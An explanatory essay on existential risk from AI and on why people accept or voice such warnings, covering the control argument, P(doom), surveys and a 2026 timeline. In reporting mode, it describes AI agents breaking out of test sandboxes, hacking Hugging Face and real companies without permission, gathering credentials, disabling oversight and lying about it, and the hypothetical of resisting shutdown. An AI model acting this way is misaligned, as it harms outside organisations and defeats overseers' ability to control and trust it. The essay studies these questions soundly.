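# Public concern about AI risk: who accepts speculative warnings, and how concern spreads

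## The claim that AI could end humanity and how it became public

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity, or that humanity permanently loses control of its future to AI. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the first decades of computing. It began to reach a wide public only in 2023, when famous AI researchers and the heads of the companies building the technology publicly endorsed it. Most people who hear the warning cannot check it, because it concerns machines that do not exist yet and experts disagree about it. How people come to accept or reject the claim is therefore a separate question from whether it is true.

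### The argument

People use the word "doom" both for AI systems slipping out of human control and for people using AI to do enormous harm.

The argument about control starts from continued progress in AI, which most experts expect, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. If a future system surpasses people at planning, persuasion and hacking, what it does will depend on its goals, and developers do not write those goals by hand. They train a model on examples and rewards, and they cannot fully predict the resulting behaviour. Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend.

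Researchers can easily produce small cases of this. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that their answers were correct, but the answers did not improve. In another, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Neither error hurt anyone. The fear is that a system that can outplan its supervisors could make a similar error. It might hide what it was doing and resist being switched off, because it could not achieve any goal while off. The argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious.

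A misaligned system also needs a way to act, such as access to the internet, to money or to a power grid. Competing companies have reasons to grant that access early and to spend less on safeguards. If people then cannot regain control, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses, researchers call this loss of control. Some of them think it could end in human extinction. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has since joined its board, expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if companies build it without better methods of alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes this alongside a scenario in which AI improves AI faster than people can follow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also applies the term to a slower shift, in which AI systems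 gradually gather economic, cultural and governmental influence while people passively give it up.

The second danger is misuse, in which the AI does what a malicious user asks. Aligning the AI better with its user's wishes would not prevent this. The usual example is biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international group of experts who warned that AI is lowering the expertise a person needs to misuse biology. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. It is hard to judge how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back.

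Many experts reject the loss-of-control scenario. Some think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

### P(doom)

Many researchers summarize their view as a P(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among AI researchers and the online communities around them, and spread in 2023. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a sample of estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, says 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner whom the press calls the "godfather of AI", has said between 10% and 20%. Yann LeCun,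 the founder of AMI Labs, thinks any figure is a wild guess and considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

These estimates vary partly because people are estimating different things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters short of extinction, and he didn't specify a time frame. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

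The numbers also lack the track record that makes an ordinary forecast useful. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives the example of a skilled forecaster who puts the chance of a ceasefire at 17%. That figure is useful because the forecaster has said 17% about hundreds of other events, and roughly 17% of them happened. Nobody has such a record for the end of humanity. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that experts have little empirical evidence to work from, so they fall back on their best guesses. Hinton says that people who offer such probabilities, himself included, are "just giving you their gut feeling".

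When a researcher gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, the number can mean roughly that they cannot rule it out and have no good way of measuring it. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. In aviation, risk figures rest on tests and crash records, and nobody would board a plane with that level of risk. Readers who treat the AI estimate the same way are wrong to assume it is as precise, but their conclusion that it calls for caution is harder to dismiss. A person who sincerely believes the risk is 10% has much the same reason for caution whether the figure is measured or guessed. Hubinger presented his number as a sincere belief, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans."

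### From 2023 to the summer of 2026

Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023, and DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) carried the news around the world. Some readers took his departure as a protest against Google. Hinton corrected them in a post quoted in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", which he thought had behaved very responsibly.

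Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to a short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), worries about the most severe risks can be "difficult to voice", and the statement was meant to open up discussion. The statement gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen, so people with very different values of p(doom) could sign it.

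For the next three years, until an incident in July 2026, the public case rested largely on forecasts and laboratory experiments. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. They found a way online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that the answers to their test were there. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) recounts that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages in a week on an improvised message board, and about 700 taking part in the attack. OpenAI made its part public on 21 July, and by the next day *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue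 and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) was reporting the story for a general audience.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a different failure from OpenAI's. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one, so they treated real companies as part of the exercise. One model kept attacking after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning, while a newer one stopped at that point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions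 online.

In September, while these incidents were still recent, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

### What has happened and what is still a forecast

As of December 2026, several parts of the warning describe real events. AI agents have escaped test environments, broken into companies unconnected to the test and coordinated through unapproved channels, all without a human directing them to. In laboratory experiments, models have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Leading models can now often tell a test from real use. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks.

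The catastrophe remains a forecast, and so do the steps just before it. No AI system has taken and kept control against people determined to get it back. OpenAI's agents had been getting online without permission since May, but the company stopped the test runs and locked away the model mainly responsible. No known biological attack has caused mass deaths with AI's help.

It is less clear whether any system has pursued a lasting goal of its own. Anthropic saw no sign of one in its three incidents. OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that some of them dropped their assigned tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the benefit of the group. That resembles what the theory predicts, since access is useful for almost any goal, but it is far from a plan to escape human control permanently.

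The expert review from February used evidence only up to December 2025. In it, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require, and that agents could not yet work on their own for long periods. In the summer, agents kept up a campaign against outside systems for days, which weakens the second conclusion more than the first. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, placed the summer's cases at Level 2 on its own scale for such events in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

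Observers disagree about how much the incidents prove. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments, and the models were trying to complete security tests with their safeguards relaxed. OpenAI called its own incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and added that it might be the last one we get. Weak test environments explain how the agents got out, but not why they would break into a stranger's servers to look up the answers to a test. The argument about control starts from this gap between the task people set and what the system does. The incidents make the early steps of that argument more believable, but they don't provide a way to estimate the probability of extinction.

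### Speculative claims and contrarian claims

A speculative claim is a claim about the future that present evidence cannot settle. A contrarian claim contradicts what most recognised authorities say at the time. A claim is often both, but it can be either one alone.

The prediction that AI will keep improving until 2030 is speculative, because a shortage of data or energy could still slow progress. Most experts expect it to come true, so it is not contrarian. The idea that the agents attacked Hugging Face because they had become sentient fits the comparisons with the *Terminator* films that people drew online. This idea concerns the cause of something that has already happened, so it is not speculative in this sense, but it does contradict expert opinion. Computer scientists whom Tuquero interviewed attributed the attack to how developers train agents and the tasks they set them, and Maarten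 Sap of Carnegie Mellon University said of the possible causes that "sentience is not one of them".

Every version of the extinction warning is speculative, but only the stronger versions are contrarian. There is no consensus against the view that extinction is possible and deserves attention, since some of the most cited people in the field hold it and others of similar standing do not. Yampolskiy's near-certainty that AI will end humanity is contrarian. Predictions can also stop being speculative. In 2023 it was speculative to predict that AI agents would leave a test environment and hack an outside company on their own initiative, and three years later this had happened.

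### Two polling terms

Most evidence about the public's view of these claims comes from polls. A representative sample is a group that matches the whole population in age, income, party loyalty and so on, either because the pollsters chose it that way or because they weighted the answers afterwards. A margin of error is the range around a result that probably contains the figure for the whole population. For example, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, questioned 2,407 American adults in June 2023 and estimated that 13% saw no chance of extinction from AI by 2100, with a range of 11.1% to 14.6%.

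## Why some people accept claims that cannot yet be checked

People accept the warning that AI could end humanity for three main reasons, even though they cannot test it. They may be generally inclined to believe extraordinary or anti-establishment claims, including this one. They may weigh the arguments and find them convincing. They may also believe the warning because of who gives it. Most people probably have more than one of these reasons.

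Surveys should show a different pattern for each route. If a general readiness to believe explains acceptance, believers should score high on conspiracy mentality, the tendency to believe that hidden groups control events. They should also accept unrelated claims, such as that an alien invasion could wipe us out, and the quality of the argument should make little difference. If people judge the arguments, their view of the warning should depend on their answers to narrower questions, such as whether AI systems will have goals of their own. Views should also differ between people who know the arguments and people who don't. If people defer to others, their views should depend on whom they trust, so the same argument should persuade more people when it comes from someone they respect. Many believers should also find it hard to explain how the catastrophe would happen.

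### A general readiness to believe

No published study appears to test whether conspiracy mentality, open-mindedness or belief in science fiction predicts belief in existential risk from AI. Psychologists have instead studied two related outcomes. One is a negative attitude to AI, which means disliking it, thinking badly of it and wanting to avoid it. The other is belief in a conspiracy involving AI, such as that governments secretly use it to control people. A person can hold either without thinking that AI could wipe out humanity, and someone who likes AI and uses it every day can still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

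In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) surveyed 298 Americans from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. To measure conspiracy mentality, the researchers asked how far participants agreed with five statements, including that many important things happen "which the public is never informed about". Another twelve statements measured attitudes towards AI, covering what participants thought and felt about it and how they meant to behave towards it.

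People with a stronger conspiracy mentality liked AI somewhat less on average, with a correlation of −0.22, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect opposite one. The link was just as strong after the researchers adjusted for age, gender and eight other personality traits. Conspiracy mentality accounted for an extra 4% of the differences in attitude between people, and everything the researchers measured accounted for 14%, so a person's conspiracy mentality score was a poor guide to what they thought of AI.

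*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) measured conspiracy beliefs about AI in four studies with 1,897 participants. In the first, 300 Americans rated ten statements. Five accused governments, companies or other powerful people of using AI for secret purposes, and five accused AI itself, for example of collecting information "in order to monitor and control humanity". People who agreed with one set usually agreed with the other (a correlation of 0.78), so the researchers combined the two. Conspiracy beliefs were more common among people who thought AI could operate without human help (0.32) and less common among people who thought its interests matched ours (−0.19). The beliefs were not clearly related to how intelligent people thought AI was.

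The other three studies were experiments. In one, 400 Americans read about ShopWise, an invented AI that recommends products in a shopping app. They read either that it needed instructions from users or that it acted independently, and either that it served the users' interests or that it served the developers'. On a scale from 1 to 7, conspiracy beliefs about ShopWise averaged 3.74 when it acted independently and 2.83 when it needed instructions, and 3.61 when it served the developers and 2.97 when it served the users. Zhao and colleagues found smaller effects in the same direction with an invented banking chatbot, and successfully repeated the shopping experiment in the United States and China.

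The two features that made people suspicious, independence and conflicting interests, are also premises of the argument about losing control of AI. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, the difference in suspicion came from what participants had read about the system rather than from a fixed tendency to suspect plots. Participants still went further than the descriptions justified, since a shopping app's ability to work without instructions does not imply a plan to control society. Zhao and colleagues did not measure conspiracy mentality, so their results cannot show whether conspiracy-minded people reacted more strongly.

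The closest thing to a direct test comes from Turkey, where Lin, Brailovskaia and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Future*, developed a questionnaire on AI conspiracy beliefs and gave it to 788 adults. They recruited participants mostly through social media, and the average age was 25. Scores had a correlation of 0.51 with belief in conspiracy theories in general, such as that someone is hiding evidence of contact with aliens. The correlation was 0.44 for the part of the questionnaire about AI and global control.

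These relationships are much stronger than the one Stein and colleagues found, but it is unclear what the questionnaire measures. Lin and colleagues started with 49 statements and later cut the list to 30. One of the original 49 was the prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence and become able to rule humans. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both consider something like this possible. The prediction involves no hidden group or secret plan, so it is a speculative claim and not a conspiracy theory. If a questionnaire mixes the two, people can score high because they have followed the public debate. That might explain why participants with graduate education scored higher than those who had only finished high school (3.75 against 3.51 out of 5), even though less educated people are usually more receptive to conspiracy theories.

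Fear may also come first and lead to conspiracy belief. *Why existential threats increase conspiracy beliefs* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers gave people threatening information about genetically modified food or Japan's release of nuclear waste water. The threat made people more inclined to see intentions and patterns behind events, which in turn raised their belief in conspiracies by other groups. A survey that found conspiracy-minded people among those most afraid of AI could reflect the same effect.

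Some people may be inclined to believe in catastrophes specifically. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues asked 1,409 Americans when and how they thought the world would end, then had each participant judge one of five kinds of risk (*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*). According to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, people who thought the end was near and that humans would cause it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action to prevent it. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, adds that unregulated AI was one example of technological risk, and that the pattern held after the researchers adjusted for conspiratorial thinking. This is the best evidence that a general outlook affects how people receive warnings about AI, but it is indirect, because only about a fifth of the participants judged technological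 risks and the survey cannot show which belief came first.

A readiness to believe can also make people trust AI more. *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) found that people who believed in astrology were more likely to believe an AI's predictions about their own behaviour, and that paranormal belief predicted this better than how analytically people thought. Open-mindedness is different from credulity. Psychologists call a willingness to consider other opinions and evidence against one's own "actively open-minded thinking". In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) report that people who score high on it are better at avoiding superstition and conspiracy theories. Such a person might take the warning about AI seriously because of the serious arguments for it, and reject a theory about microchips in vaccines for lack of them.

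Conspiracy-minded people might either accept or reject the warning that AI could cause human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the warning comes partly from the establishment. A person who distrusts powerful companies might conclude that their products are dangerous, or that the companies are exaggerating for their own reasons. Existing studies don't establish which reaction is more common.

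### Judging the arguments

AI experts are best placed to judge the arguments, but they disagree about them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) sent a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Of the 111 who responded, about two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table shows six of these. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists.

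| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
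| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI will be a tool without goals of its own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The experts' answers formed two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could always turn it off and that people overstated the risks. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation and thought researchers should be concerned. We would expect roughly this pattern if people judge the arguments, since someone who thinks an AI will never resist being switched off has a good reason to dismiss the scenario in which it takes over. But the same pattern could also appear if experts first decide how they feel about the danger and then adopt beliefs that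 fit.

Field also asked how well the experts knew the ideas behind the warning. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better tended to agree less that the risks were overstated, though the correlation was only −0.23. Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the experts who knew it well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

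Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about AI safety. Safety researchers are the most worried group and know AI safety terms from their jobs, so even a few of them could account for part of the correlation between familiarity and concern. That correlation is also about as weak as the one between conspiracy mentality and attitudes to AI. The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning methods, which a sceptic could use to argue that the worriers are the ones who don't understand the technology.

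If unfamiliarity were the main cause, explaining the arguments should change people's minds. Field tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four texts. Three warned about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Experts may also have settled views that a few minutes of reading will not change.

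In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed interviews released between 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, an American show that has many guests from the AI field and gives them hours to explain themselves. They used several language models to break down what the guests said into conclusions and supporting premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning and had no objections to 196.

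The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 were optimistic and the rest were neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one, even if the two speakers had never met, and looked for premises that contradicted each other. They then identified the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. On average, 40.1% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts and 11.1% were about values. Facts made up 38.6% of the premises, about twice their share of the root disagreements.

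Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are near opposite extremes on p(doom), although both regard human extinction as unacceptable and they broadly agree about what the technology can do now. LeCun expects AI to become more capable gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and modifying themselves, and argues that there would be no second chance after an existential mistake. If LeCun is right about the pace of progress, there is much less reason for several of Yampolskiy's other worries.

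The most common pessimistic argument on the podcast, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. On the other side, ten speakers argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that AI will lack dangerous drives because people design it, whereas human drives evolved.

The analysis shows that prominent speakers on both sides have relevant reasons for their views, which is more consistent with judging the arguments than with a general readiness to believe. But Koçak and colleagues studied only the reasons people gave, and a guest could have become worried by temperament or through friends and worked out the argument later. Podcast guests are also much more practised at giving reasons than their listeners. Even so, about three quarters of the conclusions in the whole collection, which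 also covers jobs and relationships, depended on at least one unstated premise, so listeners had to supply part of the argument.

### How contrarian the warning still is

Field's survey also gives a rough measure of how far the warning departs from expert opinion. People who accept its mildest version, that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, agree with 77% of respondents. Academics gave this version an average of 3.95 out of 5 and people in industry gave it 3.71, so the support did not depend on safety researchers.

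The experts were much more divided about how serious the risk is, with 43% saying people overstated it and the average answer almost exactly in the middle of the scale. Because 77% and 43% add up to more than 100%, at least one in five must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since an expert can think that a 2% chance of catastrophe deserves attention and that people who say 50% are exaggerating. Field also cites a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which roughly 40% of AI researchers put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10%. Near-certainty of doom remains contrarian, but a p(doom) of 10% is too widely held to count as a fringe view, even though most researchers would give a lower number.

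These figures are approximate. About 90% of the people Field contacted did not reply, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Everyone answered before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed some minds about whether AI systems will remain tools.

### Deference to a source

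Two thirds of the root disagreements on the podcast were about forecasts or cause and effect. Present evidence can inform these questions, but it cannot settle many of them. A listener who follows both arguments carefully will still find that LeCun and Yampolskiy expect different things, and may then have to decide whose judgment to trust.

People constantly accept claims they cannot check, and often they are right to. Few patients could check the research behind a prescription, so they rely on a doctor, who relies on other specialists. Deference works well when experts mostly agree and have a record of being right, but neither condition holds for AI extinction. Hinton and LeCun disagree about the risk, so a person who wants to defer to "the experts" has to choose between them, and may do so based on which argument sounded better or on a general suspicion of companies. Deference to experts,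 persuasion by argument and distrust of companies are therefore hard to separate in practice.

A good test of deference would give several groups the same argument and change only the author's name. Field's experiment came close, but its four texts differed in argument as well as author. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who wrote a standard textbook. Participants found his text the most convincing, but it did not change their views significantly more than the others did. But the participants were experts themselves and had less reason to defer than most people.

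*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll of members of the public at a Harvard University lecture. Before the lecture, 89 people gave an average estimate of 50.5% for existential risk from AI, and afterwards the average was 56.9%. The proportion who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%. A lecture combines arguments with the authority of the speaker and the university, so the increase could reflect people's own judgment of the arguments, deference to that authority, or both. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, so its reaction is a poor guide to how other people would react.

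The participants' confidence in their first estimates averaged only 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5. An estimate of 50% from someone who isn't confident in it may mean little more than "I don't know", and a respected speaker should be able to change it easily. Surveys of whom the public trusts cannot show whether trust leads people to accept a claim either, because people may trust a scientist for agreeing with what they already believe.

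### What the psychology of believers cannot show

Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim only because of where the belief in it came from. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that AI agents would soon attack a company without being told to, and believed this only because they liked the *Terminator* films. That would have been a bad reason, but the prediction came true. Judging whether it was true would have required evidence about AI, because knowing where the belief came from could not settle the question.

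The origins of a belief matter when we use other people's opinions as evidence. If a hundred researchers examine the arguments independently and most of them become worried, their agreement is some evidence that the worry is justified. If they are worried because they all admire the same person, their agreement is little more evidence than that person's opinion alone. If future research found that belief in AI extinction came mostly from conspiracy mentality, it would be right to give less weight to the number of believers in polls, but the probability of extinction would not change.

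Critics of the warning sometimes overlook the difference between why people believe it and whether it is true. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risks in public debate, quotes a *Washington Post* story that called existential risk from AI "purely hypothetical" and cited critics who thought the claims "sound closer to a religion than research". "Purely hypothetical" is a fair description of a speculative claim, although every catastrophe that has not happened yet is hypothetical in this sense. The comparison with religion describes the people who believe the warning. Even if it is accurate, LeCun could be wrong that AI will improve gradually enough to control.

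Psychological traits also help predict who is relaxed about AI. In the survey by Stein and colleagues, the strongest personality predictor of a positive attitude to AI was agreeableness, a tendency to be kind, cooperative and trusting. Its effect was slightly larger than that of conspiracy mentality. Discrediting people's views because of such traits would therefore count against those who are relaxed about AI as well as those who fear it. Similarly, the sceptics in Field's survey who did not know the main ideas in AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, may still be right that AI will remain a tool. The way to find out is to study whether AI systems resist being switched off.

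## What speakers gain and lose by making speculative claims

Someone who says AI could kill everyone will sound like a crank to many listeners. People who expect that reaction often say less than they believe, so what the public hears about AI depends partly on what speakers think the public will tolerate.

*Weirdness Points*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes the ability to persuade people of strange-sounding ideas as a limited resource. People ignore someone with dozens of unconventional beliefs, but they may listen to an otherwise respectable person who pushes only one. A biologist who campaigns for safer laboratories therefore has a reason to keep quiet about superintelligence, whether or not the warning about it is true, because raising it could reduce support for her campaign.

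Strange claims can also benefit the speaker. A dramatic prediction gets attention, and if it comes true the speaker gains a reputation for foresight. In parts of the technology industry, bold claims about AI can bring funding. The same person may exaggerate to investors but be more cautious with politicians.

### The self-censorship loop

Suppose a policy adviser thinks AI will probably escape human control. She expects politicians to laugh at this, so she tells them that AI might help terrorists and that the risk deserves study. They reasonably conclude from this mild statement that she is only mildly worried. The next adviser notices that nobody in these meetings mentions extinction, assumes that only cranks believe in it, and softens his own warning too. After a few rounds of this, the advisers can sound calm even though many of them are frightened.

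Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied, "My worries are much bigger than that", and talked about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years.

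Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when people in a group misjudge what the others think. *Climate of silence* (Geiger and Swim, 2016) found that people who knew others were concerned about climate change were more willing to discuss it than people who misjudged this. Those who misjudged it expected to seem less competent if they spoke up. In a second study, the researchers corrected the mistake, and concerned participants became more willing to talk. The Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* describes a 2025 study in several countries. The study's lead author, a different psychologist named Geiger, explains that silence makes other people seem not to care, which keeps the silence going.

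The evidence about AI is mostly anecdotal, and the comparison with climate change is imperfect because AI researchers disagree much more than climate scientists do. Silence could mean that many people are keeping their worry about AI to themselves, or that many aren't worried. But in Field's survey, more than three quarters of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. An expert who keeps quiet about this mild view because it seems fringe has probably misjudged their colleagues.

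People may also stay silent for reasons other than fear of ridicule. Six of the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied argued that researchers and institutions censor themselves or deny the danger because it is unsettling to think about. Others speak mildly because they are only mildly worried, and a listener usually can't tell them from people who are holding back.

### How one speaker can break the loop

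Suppose all ten members of a committee are worried about AI, but each will say so only after someone else does. Nobody speaks, and each member concludes that the other nine are calm. If one member becomes willing to go first, the other nine will follow, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

People are more likely to take a speculative warning seriously if they respect the first person to give it. A committee can dismiss an unknown enthusiast as odd, but it can less easily dismiss Geoffrey Hinton, who spent decades developing the technology he now warns about. A famous scientist near the end of a career also has less to lose than a junior researcher looking for a job.

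The 2023 statement on extinction risk was an attempt to do this with many respected speakers at once. According to the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, one aim was to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Researchers who worry privately may not know that others do too, and they can learn this from a public list of signatures. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" in remarks quoted in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", though many people would express concern privately. Critics quoted in the same article called the statement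 self-serving hype.

A credible speaker can get people to voice a belief they had kept to themselves just as easily when it is false as when it is true. Ridiculing speculative warnings also has a use, because most predictions of the end of the world have been wrong and nobody has time to investigate them all.

### The Overton window

The Overton window, named after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton, is the range of positions a politician can hold publicly at a given time without being dismissed. A position outside the window can still be true, and many politicians may privately hold it. Soares reports that some members of Congress praised his book on superintelligence in private, but none was willing to endorse it publicly.

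By September 2026 at least one senator, Bernie Sanders, was willing to go further than that. Axios reported that he had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was bringing senators together for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers".

People disagree about what moves the Overton window. A commenter on Soares's essay thought the window had shifted in Washington almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that the dinner took place in late 2024, before the AI releases that most impressed Washington. He thought stories of AI systems cheating and then hiding it had done at least as much to shift the window as the new capabilities had, and he also credited people who had spoken bluntly to politicians. These causes are hard to separate because blunt speakers use each new incident as evidence.

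A speaker can stay within the range of views the public finds acceptable and win small reforms, or speak from outside that range and try to move it. In an essay for people who worry about AI, Leahy and Gabe describe the usual reasoning for staying inside. People who state a belief that is too extreme will be taken less seriously about feasible reforms, so they choose their words tactically and avoid outright lies. Leahy and Gabe reject this reasoning because they consider it lying to hide a belief when doing so will predictably mislead people. They also think it is bad strategy, since people who all hide their beliefs can't coordinate to demand a halt.

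### The argument for bluntness

Soares thinks people who fear superintelligence should say so plainly, including in politics. He argues that listeners are good at noticing shame, so if a speaker treats the belief as embarrassing, listeners will too. Speakers can still be polite, for example by telling a senator that it's fine to disagree. But he considers it cowardly for speakers to talk only about bioweapons when their real fear is superintelligence, or to say "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" when they think the chance is large.

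Nate Soares's main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before publication, they asked roughly seven national security professionals to read it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares and Yudkowsky also had a high response rate from well-known people to whom they had only a slight connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry.

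Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment. Someone may also endorse a book to get people to discuss its subject, without believing its title. The endorsements show that a blunt warning can get a respectful hearing from serious people outside the field, but not how a hostile audience would respond.

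Soares's other case is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He advised friends who were helping to draft it to be much more explicit about extinction. They kept the milder approach, the legislature weakened the bill further, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. One of the friends concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been even weaker.

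Soares drew the opposite lesson. Senator Ted Cruz objected that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the biggest technology companies. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry, which suggested to Soares that politicians had never heard the real reason for the bill. He also thinks a demand for annual reports makes the warning less believable, because people who truly expected everyone to die would ask for more. But he admits that he and his friend each found support for what they already thought, so we can't tell from the episode who was right.

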